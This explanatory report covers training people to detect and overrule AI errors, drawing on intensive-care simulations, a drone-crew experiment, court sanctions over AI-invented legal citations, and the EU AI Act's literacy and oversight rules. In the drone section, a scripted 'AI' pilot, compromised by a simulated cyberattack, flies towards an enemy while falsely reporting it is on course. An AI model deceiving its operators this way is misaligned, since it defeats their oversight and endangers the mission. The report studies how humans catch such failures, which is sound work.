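Only 35% of the teams avoided the error, and failure to speak up was not the main reason. With no other change, about twelve teams would withhold the fluid if every colleague who heard the concern checked it, compared with about eight if every nurse who noticed the catheter spoke up. The hospital should therefore spend more of its training time on how colleagues respond, a need that a single score for speaking up would not have revealed.

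For each team, observers should also record:

- what each person would do before seeing the AI's advice, and how far that changes afterwards
- what the person who objects gives as evidence, and how long it takes them to do so
- whether the objection is to the AI's output or to a colleague's own judgement
- how often the team challenges correct advice, and how long this delays treatment

The first measure would detect when advice influences physicians even though they reject it, as unsafe advice influenced the London physicians' doses. The order and timing of events matter because Bienefeld's teams differed in what happened after they looked at the ventilator, not in how often they looked. Video is enough for most of this. Eye-tracking is less practical, since it worked for only half of the London physicians and could not show what they understood.

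Afterwards, the team would watch the recording and discuss it, as Bienefeld's participants did. The hospital should promise not to use the recordings to discipline staff. Otherwise they would learn to hide their doubts.

To find out whether the exercise works, the hospital could choose at random which teams do it first, as suggested earlier for AI courses, and test the teams on new patients with different AI errors. A trial of about 45 teams, as many as Bienefeld studied, would have a good chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 75% in the share of teams that avoid the planted error. Detecting a rise to 50% would take about 340 teams. Most hospitals don't have that many, so several hospitals would have to run the same exercise and pool their results.

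## Drone crews trained with an artificial teammate

Unlike the two intensive-care studies, an experiment at Arizona State University trained people to deal with an AI's errors. The participants crewed a simulated drone and believed that their pilot was an AI. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) compared a course that taught crews to exchange information earlier, a course that taught them to expect mistakes from the pilot, and a basic course. The crews who learned to exchange information earlier coped better with the pilot's failures, although the researchers had designed the course on expecting mistakes for that purpose.

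### How a crew takes a photograph

Each of the 30 crews had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot, who communicated by text chat. The navigators and photographers were 60 people aged 18 to 33 from the university and the surrounding area. Each crew's navigator and photographer sat in the same room, separated by a partition. The researchers told them that the pilot was a computer program with limited language, but it was actually a member of the research team in another room, following a script. This method, which psychologists call a Wizard of Oz experiment, let the researchers stage the "AI's" failures at planned times.

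The crew had to photograph targets on the ground. Each photograph required three steps:

1. **Information:** the navigator tells the pilot where the target is and what limits apply to speed and altitude.
2. **Negotiation:** the pilot and the photographer match the aircraft's speed and altitude to the camera's settings.
3. **Feedback:** the photographer takes the picture, checks it and tells the others whether they can move on.

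In an invented example, the navigator sends a target with a minimum altitude of 2,000 feet. The photographer needs the aircraft below 3,000 feet for a sharp picture, so the pilot descends to 2,500. If the photographer then forgets to report that the picture is good, the pilot keeps circling and the crew loses time.

### Failures of the equipment and of the agent

After the training, each crew flew five 40-minute missions, with 11 to 13 targets per mission. The first mission had no failures, and the other four had two each.

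Four of the eight failures affected only the equipment. The photographer or the pilot lost flight data, the photographer's messages stopped reaching the pilot, or all the screens went dark one after another. The crew could overcome most of these by having someone else relay the data from their screen or by sending messages through a third person. They usually had seven minutes to overcome the failure and take a good photograph.

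Three failures affected the agent itself. In one, the pilot kept requesting information it had already received, and in another it applied the wrong speed and altitude. The crew had to keep sending the correct information until the pilot processed it correctly. In the third, during the last mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards an enemy position while reporting that it was on course. The crew had to notice that the aircraft's path did not match the pilot's messages and alert an outside intelligence contact. This task resembles speaking up about an AI's error more closely than anything in the intensive-care studies, but the main analysis pooled it with the other two agent failures. The eighth failure combined both kinds, and the researchers left it out.

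### Two ideas about what crews need

The researchers based the training on an earlier experiment that compared the three most effective crews with the three least effective. Crews seemed to need to share information promptly when equipment failed and to persist when the agent failed. The researchers thought this persistence depended on recognising that the agent had failed without giving up on it. They designed coordination training for equipment failures and calibration training for agent failures.

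All the crews spent 30 minutes on slides and 40 minutes on a practice mission.

| | Control | Coordination training | Calibration training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slides | Basic tasks and controls | Also showed what information each teammate had, and encouraged sharing it | Also warned that the agent was still in development and made mistakes, and that crews needed to persist |
| Agent in the practice mission | Waited 60 seconds before sending or requesting key information | Waited 20 seconds | Waited 60 seconds, and once replied late, after which a researcher told the crew to send the message again |

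In coordination training, the agent was meant to teach by example. It soon asked for the next target's limits if the navigator had not sent them, and it volunteered its own information early. Johnson and colleagues expected the crew to pick up this rhythm, a process they call entrainment, and to keep it in the real missions, when the agent went back to waiting 60 seconds.

### The anticipation ratio

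To measure whether crews gave each other information before anyone had to ask, the researchers used the anticipation ratio:

anticipation ratio = information sent / information requested

Two observers counted status updates, suggestions and plans as information sent. They counted questions about a teammate's status and repeated requests as information requested.

Suppose a crew sends 90 pieces of information and makes 60 requests in a mission, for a ratio of 1.5. The navigator then starts sending speed limits before the pilot asks, so the crew sends 100 pieces and makes 50 requests, and the ratio rises to 2. But the crew could also have reached 2 without sharing more information, by sending the same 90 pieces and making only 45 requests.

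An earlier analysis of the crews' text messages, *Training and Verbal Communications in Human-Autonomy Teaming under Degraded Conditions* (Johnson, Demir and colleagues, 2020), helps to rule this out. Crews with coordination training sent information more often than the other two groups, but all three groups requested it equally often.

A high ratio is not always desirable, either. A crew lowers its ratio when it rightly repeats a request to a confused pilot. A follow-up study of simulated drone crews, listed alongside *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration* in the US National Science Foundation's repository, found that requests for information were particularly important to success during failures. An instructor who rewarded only a high ratio could discourage crews from asking for information when they most need it.

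### What each course achieved

| Outcome | Coordination training compared with control | Calibration training compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation ratio | Higher (p = 0.030) | No clear difference (p = 0.517) |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Higher (p = 0.007) | No clear difference (p = 0.173) |
| Equipment failures overcome | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Agent failures overcome | More (p = 0.024) | No improvement found |
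| Trust in the pilot after the last mission, one question | No clear difference (p = 0.164) | Higher (p = 0.002) |

Training had a large effect on communication. Judging by the test statistic, it accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation between crews in the anticipation ratio.

The effect on efficiency was much smaller. Crews started with 1,000 points for each target and lost one for every second near it, plus 200 if they missed the photograph. The paper gives the effect size (partial eta squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that the training accounts for) as 0.07. This looks like a misprint, because the test statistic beside it implies about 0.007, and a follow-up test of the same difference gives 0.01. So the training explained about 1% of the variation or less. The analysis also seems to treat about a thousand targets as separate observations, although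 the researchers assigned training to only 30 crews. That would make the result look more certain than it is.

The paper reports no odds ratio or other measure of effect size for agent failures. Each group of ten crews faced 30 of these failures. As a rough guide, the p-value would be similar if one group overcame 15 and the other overcame 23 or 24. A difference of that size would matter in practice, but it could change considerably if a few crews performed unusually badly.

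The researchers had expected coordination training to help with equipment failures, but it made no measurable difference there. Johnson and colleagues suggest that equipment failures required crews to find new routes for information, whereas the training had them practise only the usual one. Agent failures required less inventive coordination, so promptly sending the pilot what it needed may have been enough. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested in another experiment.

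The experiment also can't show that the agent's example produced the benefit, because the crews with coordination training had seen slides about what their teammates knew and needed. The slides alone might have produced some of the benefit. If so, employers who can't reprogram their AI could still get some of it by using similar slides.

### Steadier trust without better performance

Crews with calibration training agreed with the statement "I trusted the pilot" about as much after the fifth mission as after the first. The other crews' trust declined more, and the effect was large (partial eta squared of 0.35). However, a longer, eight-question questionnaire about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill showed no significant difference between the groups.

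Trust that stays steady may also be poorly calibrated. By the end, the pilot had misinterpreted messages, used the wrong settings and flown towards the enemy while reporting otherwise, so people who trusted it less may have been right. The researchers did not compare the trust ratings with the pilot's reliability, so they could not tell whose trust was more accurate. Coordination training helped crews overcome more agent failures but did not keep their trust as high. Ratings were a poor guide to behaviour, as they were for the Berlin students, whose trust recovered while their checking stayed thorough.

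One reason calibration training did not improve performance may be that crews had few ways to act on their trust. Only the AI pilot could steer the drone, so a crew that doubted the pilot could either keep trying or give up. A physician who doubts an AI's diagnosis can ignore it and make another. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that calibrated trust might matter more where people have such alternatives. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about working through an AI's failure than about deciding whether to follow its advice.

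The practice may also have been too narrow. During calibration training, crews experienced one late reply, but later they faced a pilot that misunderstood or deceived them. Similarly, in the experiments on exposure to failures, people became more careful mainly about the kind of failure they had experienced.

Persistence may be hard to teach with a warning. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, studied the same kind of crew and found that when things went wrong, the two humans trusted each other more and sent each other more information before it was needed. Trust and this early sharing of information both fell between the humans and the supposed AI. But if the pilot has misunderstood a message, the humans need to keep sending it information. Coordination training may have helped because it gave crews a habit of messaging the pilot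 that did not depend on how much they trusted it.

### How far the result reaches

Real AI systems fail less predictably than a person playing one, who can fail exactly when the experiment requires it. The simulated pilot also had limited language and did not learn. A current language model can discuss a problem at length and convincingly justify a wrong course, which might make the cyberattack much harder to detect.

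The participants were not professional drone crews and had trained for little more than an hour. Experienced crews might gain less, either because they already share information early or because a single practice mission could not change their habits, as with the anaesthetists in Boston.

The experiment took about seven hours, so it cannot show whether the training would still help a week later. In the earlier analysis of text messages, the increase in information sent seemed to fade over the missions. The later paper describes the training's effects as lasting and reports no significant change over time in its effect on the anticipation ratio, but with ten crews per group, the study could easily have missed some fading.

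### Later experiments with artificial teammates

Newer studies partly support training people by having them interact with an AI, but none of those discussed here repeats the Arizona comparison or tests whether trained people handle more of an agent's failures.

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) describes the study with the setting closest to a drone crew's. Sixty people, nearly all experienced video-game players, each flew a simulated surveillance aircraft alongside a second aircraft controlled by a rule-based AI. Each pair had to identify targets and, at greater risk, the weapons carried by hostile ones. Before the four rounds, a third of the participants read a six-page description of the AI, a third flew a practice round with it, and a third did neither.

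Both kinds of preparation led people to assign the agent sooner to the dangerous job of identifying weapons, which made sense because its aircraft could withstand more damage. The unprepared group moved towards the same strategy in later rounds. Average scores barely differed, at 1,287 for those who prepared by reading, 1,295 for those who practised and 1,275 for the unprepared group.

Reading and practice had different drawbacks. Many people who trained by reading left all the risk to the agent, which reliably earned about 1,300 points but ruled out the bonus for finishing early. People who had practised were more willing to try the agent's automatic mode, but reported more effort and frustration. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documents, structured practice and free exploration, which is reasonable, but no group in their study received that combination.

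Guided practice can also make people use an agent more without necessarily helping them. In Wu, Lange and colleagues (2024), *Scaffolded versus Self-Paced Training for Human-Agent Teams*, eight volunteers built train networks in virtual reality with an agent that followed spoken commands. Four practised as they liked, and only one of them later used the agent. The other four had to give it tasks on a schedule during practice, and all of them went on using it, about once for every twelve actions of their own, but they did not perform better.

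A later study by the same group was more encouraging. In *Training Humans for Robust Human-Agent Teaming*, Lange, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that people who had guided practice on a logistics task used the agent more effectively and tended to score higher. Calling on the agent helped most when the stakes were highest. A course could therefore teach people when to ask for help, since the number of requests alone is a poor measure of how useful they were.

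Coordination training with an artificial teammate depends on people learning good teamwork from a machine and then using it with each other. In *Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially Observable Environment*, Chestnut Chang, Jensen and colleagues (2025) examined this by training people for a cooperative game with either a human or an autonomous partner, then having them play with a human they had not met before. The paper's 2024 preprint describes the findings as mixed, so an artificial partner is not yet a proven substitute for a human one.

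### Training with language models

The largest of the newer experiments used Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built on large language models. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who worked in pairs to write a one-page plan for using AI in their department. Half the pairs worked however they liked. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript.

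Pairs required to follow the procedure did worse than pairs who chose their own method. Only 71 of the 97 pairs assigned the procedure produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 others. Their plans averaged 10.7 points out of 22, compared with 15.6 for the others. Many never managed to follow the procedure, but even the 22 pairs who reported following it scored below the group who chose their own method.

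The size of the harm is uncertain. The language model that graded the plans tended to score longer ones higher, which accounts for about a third of the gap. All the pairs with the procedure worked in the afternoon and all the others worked in the morning, although Farach and colleagues argue that tiredness alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

This is consistent with the Arizona result because the two experiments made different demands. The drone crews practised an exchange that their task already required, then worked without further instruction. The Gap employees had to follow an unfamiliar procedure during a timed task, and Copilot had to draft a plan with little information about their department. A procedure for working with AI can take more time than it saves, so employers should try it on real tasks before making it compulsory.

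The same employees then wrote a second document alone. Those from the afternoon group had training that presented Copilot as a "thought partner", while the others learned its basic features. The thought-partner group earned full marks more often (77% compared with 62%), but average scores did not clearly differ. This is weak evidence for the training because Farach and colleagues chose to compare full marks only after seeing how many people had reached the maximum, and fewer than half of those assigned to the thought-partner training submitted anything. The experiment also did not measure whether either group caught Copilot's mistakes.

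Language models may also be poor at passing on habits of communication. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs on a task of describing shapes to a partner. In earlier versions of this task, human pairs gradually developed short names for the shapes. In the mixed pairs, people often proposed such names, but the model did not adopt them.

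A developer who wanted to use coordination training with a language model could not assume that the model would demonstrate good coordination by default. They could program it to request missing information after 20 seconds, as the Arizona pilot did, and check that it does so. Crews could then train with either that version or an ordinary one before they all fly with the same agent. The missions should include real errors by the model and equipment failures that force crews to reroute their messages. Johnson and colleagues note that all-human teams have benefited from practising with such disruptions, which their own coordination training left out.

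## Lawyers who filed citations invented by AI

Language models sometimes invent court cases that look genuine, an error known as hallucination. When lawyers cite such cases, a judge can demand sworn statements about who used the AI and who checked its output. The resulting court filings show what professionals did at work, with real clients and penalties.

The first widely known case was Mata v. Avianca, in which a federal court in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty in June 2023 after lawyers filed fake court opinions and at first defended them as real. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity would keep other lawyers from making the same mistake, an assumption he now calls naive. In 2024, the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI. According to Vaquill, a legal data company, the opinion says that managing lawyers should set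 clear policies on AI use and that the amount of checking needed depends on the tool and the task.

### An outline that passed between two firms

In Lacey v. State Farm, a policyholder accused the insurer of handling a claim in bad faith. Her lawyers, from the firms Ellis George and K&L Gates, wanted the insurer to release internal documents. In April 2025 the special master handling the dispute, retired judge Michael Wilner, asked both sides for a brief. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published his later order with the lawyers' sworn statements, so readers can follow the text from one lawyer to the next.

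Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George and the most senior lawyer on the team, was busy preparing for a trial. He gathered notes using Gemini, Google's general chatbot, and AI tools sold to lawyers, including CoCounsel. He then emailed the K&L Gates lawyers an outline with case citations. He did not tell them that he had used AI, and they did not ask.

An associate at K&L Gates turned the outline into a brief. He checked the cases he had found but not Copeland's, because he had once worked at Ellis George and assumed the firm had already checked them. A K&L Gates partner commented on the draft and assumed Ellis George would check the citations before filing. Copeland assumed someone had checked them. Any of them could have found the errors by looking up the cases.

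About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. Wilner discovered this because he found the brief interesting enough to look up its sources. He emailed the lawyers about two citations he could not verify. About two hours later they filed a new version that fixed those two but still contained about half a dozen other errors. In an accompanying email, they said the two had been "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. They checked every citation only after Wilner ordered them to explain themselves under oath.

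Wilner found that the lawyers' collective conduct was tantamount to bad faith. He criticised them for using AI without disclosing it and for not checking its output, and thought the second filing was perhaps the worst part. He threw out the briefs, refused the request for documents and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He accepted the lawyers' apologies and did not penalise them individually. Their client, who had done nothing wrong, lost her chance to get the documents through this request.

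Copeland's firm had recently introduced him to CoCounsel at a training session, and he knew the California bar's guidance and his duty to double-check sources. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using such tools until they had been trained on them, but they still received AI-generated text in an email from another firm. Even if they had known exactly how language models fail, they could still have trusted the outline, because they thought they were relying on a colleague.

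### A firm that had rules on AI

In June 2023, the general counsel of Butler Snow, a large US firm, warned all its lawyers by email that a language model's output can look perfectly researched and be wholly inaccurate. Lawyers needed written permission from the head of their practice group to use the technology for research, and then had to check the results by traditional methods. In May 2025, the firm still filed two motions containing five false citations from ChatGPT.

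The firm was defending a former head of Alabama's prison system against a prisoner's lawsuit. In her sanctions order, *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), Judge Anna Manasco of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama described what each lawyer had done.

William Cranford drafted both motions and sent them to his supervisors. One supervisor, the partner Matthew Reeves, asked ChatGPT for cases to support two points of law and added what it gave him. He knew the firm's policy but did not follow it or look up the cases. Cranford corrected the grammar, then signed and filed the motions. He did not know that Reeves had used ChatGPT, and he did not normally check citations that his supervisors added.

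William Lunsford, who led the group, did not read one motion and skimmed the other. He relied on an understanding within the group that whoever adds a citation has checked it. He told the court that in more than ten years he had never known Reeves to add a citation without checking it. Manasco pointed out that Lunsford had described no procedure that would have allowed him to notice if Reeves had done so. The prisoner's lawyers found the false citations.

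Although only Reeves had known about the AI, Manasco found the conduct of all three tantamount to bad faith. She reprimanded them publicly, removed them from the case and referred them to the licensing authorities. They also had to send her order to their clients, opponents and judges in every pending case. She released two other lawyers who were named on the motions but had not worked on them.

She released the firm as well, because it had made reasonable efforts to prevent such misconduct. Firms therefore have a reason to adopt a policy whether or not it works, since it can protect them from sanctions even when it fails to stop their lawyers. Butler Snow's policy controlled who could start using AI but relied on lawyers to obey it. The group's routine didn't require anyone to open the cited sources before filing.

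These citations were much easier to check than GPT-4's answer at BCG, and Manasco thought even a spot check would have exposed them, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain why the lawyers filed them. Cranford trusted his supervisors, and respect for seniority is also one reason people stay silent in operating theatres.

### What the number of cases can show

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It also includes some in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed. On 10 October 2026 the database held 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them from the United States. Vaquill counted 885 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. The cases involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and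 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 in 2026.

These figures could rise even if training works, because lawyers have been using AI more, opponents and judges have learned to look for invented cases, and more people know where to report them. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings in one year, 1% contain an invented case and courts catch a fifth of those. The database would gain 20 entries. Two years later, lawyers use AI for 60,000 filings, training has halved the error rate to 0.5% and courts catch half of the errors. The database would gain 150 entries, more than seven times as many.

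The database also has no comparison group. It does not record whether a lawyer had taken a course, and it leaves out lawyers who look up every case. Many of the people in it are not lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64% of his 100 entries to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers, and warns that the figures do not establish who makes more errors.

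Manasco used the count to argue that fines do not work, writing that if they were an effective deterrent, there would not be so many cases to cite. But the count is not enough to support her conclusion, because nobody knows how many more lawyers would have filed invented cases without the fines. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that most of 51 US fines were below $5,000.

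*Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports research that found the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Training might explain the fall, but so might better models, or courts that no longer write about each incident.

A firm could learn more by auditing its own work. After the Alabama case, Butler Snow paid another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from cases involving the same lawyers. The auditors found no other invented citations, so the lapse seems to have been unusual for these lawyers.

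An audit could also compare lawyers who have taken a course with others still waiting for it, but it would need many filings because the errors are rare. If 1% of filings contained an invented case and the course halved that share, the firm would need to audit about 4,700 filings from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Planting false citations in practice briefs would take less work. If the course raised the share of lawyers who find the error from 50% to 80%, about 40 lawyers in each group would be enough to detect the difference, although this would measure what they learned and not what they do under a deadline.

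### What courts and firms now require

Some judges require lawyers to disclose their use of AI as well as check their citations. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* describes a policy that José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, adopted in May 2025. Anyone filing a document must identify the parts that AI generated, name the tools, and certify that they have checked all the citations. Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules in May 2026 to require verification that the legal authorities in filings exist and are accurately cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

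Courts disagree on whether such rules are needed. Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a certification rule and declined to adopt it. The Ninth Circuit, also a federal appeals court, imposed a two-year certification requirement on one firm after sanctioning its lawyers in June 2026.

Butler Snow promised more training for the whole firm and a compulsory check, before filing, that each citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. It also said it needed to make clear that junior lawyers must verify what they sign, even if a senior lawyer sent it to them.

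None of the evidence covered here compares lawyers who had to take a course or certify their citations with lawyers who did not. A certificate alone may not change much. Cranford told the court he understood that his signature already meant he had verified the motions, and ordering the students in Skitka's study to verify their aid's directives had no measurable effect. Requiring lawyers to disclose which AI tools were used might do more, because they would need to ask colleagues whether they had used any.

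A duty may be harder to skip if it produces something others can inspect. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) lists a proposal by Shay Elbaum that anyone who cites an unpublished case should attach a copy. This would force someone to look for the case. The copy would have to come from a legal database, because a chatbot can invent an opinion as well as a citation.

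When Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain the errors, he required one of two named partners to review every citation personally and attest to the result. Within three days the lawyers had gone through the whole brief and listed its errors. This is a small piece of evidence for naming a checker. It shows that the task was manageable, but the lawyers were under threat of sanctions, so it doesn't show how well a named checker would work in ordinary practice.

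### Handing over work that contains AI text

Both cases suggest that a course should cover what lawyers tell each other when they pass on a draft, as well as how they use AI themselves. The person handing it over should say where they used AI and what they have checked. The team should also give one named person the duty to open every source before filing. An invented handover note might read:

"I used CoCounsel and Gemini to find the cases in parts 2 and 3. I have read the cases in part 2 but have not opened any in part 3. Priya will open every source in the final version, including mine, and tell us when she has finished."

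With such a note, the K&L Gates associate would have known that nobody had checked the outline. The note also keeps several people from each assuming that another will do the checking. The named person should check every citation, even if the note doesn't mention AI, because colleagues may forget to disclose that they used it or, like Reeves, may be using it against the rules. This includes citations from specialist tools. A 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library found that legal research systems that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer versions may do better.

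Opening a source means more than confirming that the case exists, as four citations from the two cases show.

| Citation | What was wrong | How a checker would find it |
|---|---|---|
| Booth v. Allstate (Lacey) | No such case | Search for the case |
| National Steel Products v. Superior Court (Lacey) | Real case, invented quotation | Search the opinion for the quoted words |
| United States v. Baker (Johnson) | Real case about a criminal sentence, cited as support for rights to gather evidence | Read what the court decided |
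| Wellpoint Health Networks v. Superior Court (Lacey) | Wrong page number | Turn to the page |

Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresentations of real cases and 20% were false quotations. A checker who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed nearly half of the errors.

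At ten minutes each, opening the sources for the 27 citations in the Lacey brief would have taken four and a half hours. Wilner's fees for dealing with the errors came to about $26,100. Because most briefs contain no invented cases, a named checker may become complacent after months of finding nothing. A firm could occasionally give its checkers practice briefs containing false citations, to keep them alert and see how many they catch.

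A course should also teach lawyers what to do once someone questions a citation. In *After the Hallucination*, Feldman (2026) reviewed 100 recent cases and concluded that candour, delay, concealment and blame-shifting often affect how severe the consequences are. In the June 2026 case, the Ninth Circuit told lawyers to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose where the error came from. Trainees could practise with an email like Wilner's, which questions two citations in a brief that contains nine errors. They would have to decide what to tell the judge that afternoon and whether to check the other 25 citations before filing anything else.

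## Laws that require training and the authority to overrule AI

Lawyers who file invented cases break professional duties that are older than AI. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, instead puts duties on organisations. It distinguishes providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, from deployers, who use them at work. A hospital that buys software to sort emergency patients is a deployer. Article 4 covers AI literacy for everyone who works with AI, and Articles 14 and 26 cover human oversight of high-risk systems, those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or rights.

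Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Older guides describe either the original Act or the proposal for changing it, and both differ from the current law.

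### How Article 4 changed

From 2 February 2025, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff (Data Protection Report, *AI literacy*, 2025). The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends this duty. It requires them to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

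| | Before 27 July 2026 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure sufficient AI literacy, as far as they can | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| Level each person must reach | "Sufficient", without a definition | None that the employer must guarantee |
| Duty of the Commission and national governments | None in this article | Support employers, with practical examples from the Commission |

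Employers must still take account of people's technical knowledge, experience, education and training, the setting in which they will use the AI, and the people it will affect. The duty still covers others who use AI on the organisation's behalf, such as agency nurses.

The European Commission had proposed going further, by making itself and national governments responsible for fostering AI literacy "instead of enforcing unspecified obligations on operators", as it put it in its answers to frequently asked questions. The final law kept a duty on employers but made it easier to meet. An employer still breaks the law if it does nothing, but it probably complies if it runs a suitable course, even if some of its staff learn little.

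The EU AI Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. This definition covers more than knowing facts about AI, but it doesn't mention deciding when to follow an AI's advice or telling a colleague that the advice is wrong.

### What Articles 14 and 26 add

Article 14 mainly concerns how providers design high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the current text, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

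- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but the AI Act does, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. On this bias, the Act requires only that people can remain aware of it. This is a problem for training because, in the experiments with students, a warning alone did little, and even Skitka's fuller explanation helped only with wrong directives, not with silent failures.

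Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. A nurse who uses her power to override a good system and rejects most of its advice may be harming patients. The requirement to interpret output correctly could cover this.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". These are four separate requirements, since someone can finish a course without becoming competent, and a competent nurse may lack the authority to stop a treatment. The article does not define support, but it could mean enough time to check the output or a senior colleague available by phone.

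Article 4's new sentence about not guaranteeing a level of literacy refers only to the duty in that article, so it does not appear to weaken the requirement in Article 26 that overseers be competent.

### When the duties begin

Article 4 applies now. The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to begin for many high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, which include those on medical devices. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same two dates for that article.

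Triage software could be high-risk as a listed use, as part of a medical device, or as both. A hospital should ask the supplier which route applies, and can plan for the earlier date if the answer is unclear.

A hospital should also ask about systems it already owns. The European Commission explained before the reform that the high-risk rules generally reach systems already on the market only if someone significantly modifies them. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline. The full duties could therefore apply to a hospital's new triage system but not yet to its older sepsis alert, even though staff need to be able to overrule both.

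### A hospital that buys a triage system

Suppose a hospital buys a high-risk system that reads each emergency patient's complaint, pulse, blood pressure and medical record, then assigns one of five urgency levels. A triage nurse sees the level and can change it. Sixty nurses do this work, ten of them from an agency, and a physician is in charge of each shift.

Article 4 covers all sixty nurses and the physicians who use the rankings, as well as the technicians who operate the system for the hospital. It does not require everyone to take the same course: a new agency nurse may need to learn what the five levels mean, while a technician may need to know how a missing blood-pressure reading affects the result. The hospital must also consider the patients, some of whom may be children or unable to describe their symptoms in the local language.

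Article 26 requires the hospital to choose who oversees the system. If the hospital names the triage nurses, they need the competence and authority to change a patient's triage level. If it names only the shift physician, it might comply by training the physician and telling the nurses to call with any doubts. But the physician may be treating someone else when a nurse sees that the system has ranked a patient too low. A hospital could therefore name a qualified overseer and still leave its nurses in the same position as Adam Hart in Nevada, who knew what the alert had missed but couldn't change the treatment.

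| Question | What the Act requires | What it leaves to the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns about the system? | Everyone who operates or uses it for the hospital | How to group staff, and how long each course lasts |
| What do they learn? | Content suited to their background, the setting and the patients | Whether they practise on cases where the system is wrong |
| Who can overrule it? | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Whether these are nurses, physicians or both |
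| What if a nurse who is not an overseer disagrees? | No specific procedure | Whom to call, how fast, and what happens to the patient meanwhile |
| Must the hospital show that decisions improved? | No explicit requirement | Whether to measure them |

For some biometric systems that identify people from a distance, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify an identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The Act sets no such rule for triage. Having two nurses check every case would slow down an emergency department, though separate checks might catch more errors than Skitka's pairs did by watching the same display together.

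Article 26 also requires the hospital to act if it has reason to think that the system may endanger people even when staff follow the instructions. The hospital must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay. Nurses who notice that the system keeps ranking confused patients too low therefore need a way to report this to someone who can act on it.

The hospital must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent that it controls them. If the logs record both the level the system proposed and the level the nurse chose, the hospital could compare them with what turned out to be wrong with the patient to see how often nurses follow right advice and overrule wrong advice. The Act does not require this analysis.

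### What counts as compliance

The European Commission's main guidance is *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers that it first published on 7 May 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Publishes Q&A on AI Literacy*. The guidance interprets the old Article 4, so its references to a sufficient level of literacy are out of date, but much of its practical advice still fits the new wording.

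Under the guidance, an organisation should make sure that staff have a general understanding of AI, including which systems the organisation uses. It should also work out whether it is a provider or a deployer, consider the risks of each system, and then design training around these answers and what staff already know. Even a company whose staff use ChatGPT only to write advertisements or translate text should tell them about risks such as hallucination.

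In many cases, asking staff to read the instructions may not be enough. For high-risk systems, the guidance cites Article 26 and says that relying on the instructions is not enough. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, reproduces this advice.

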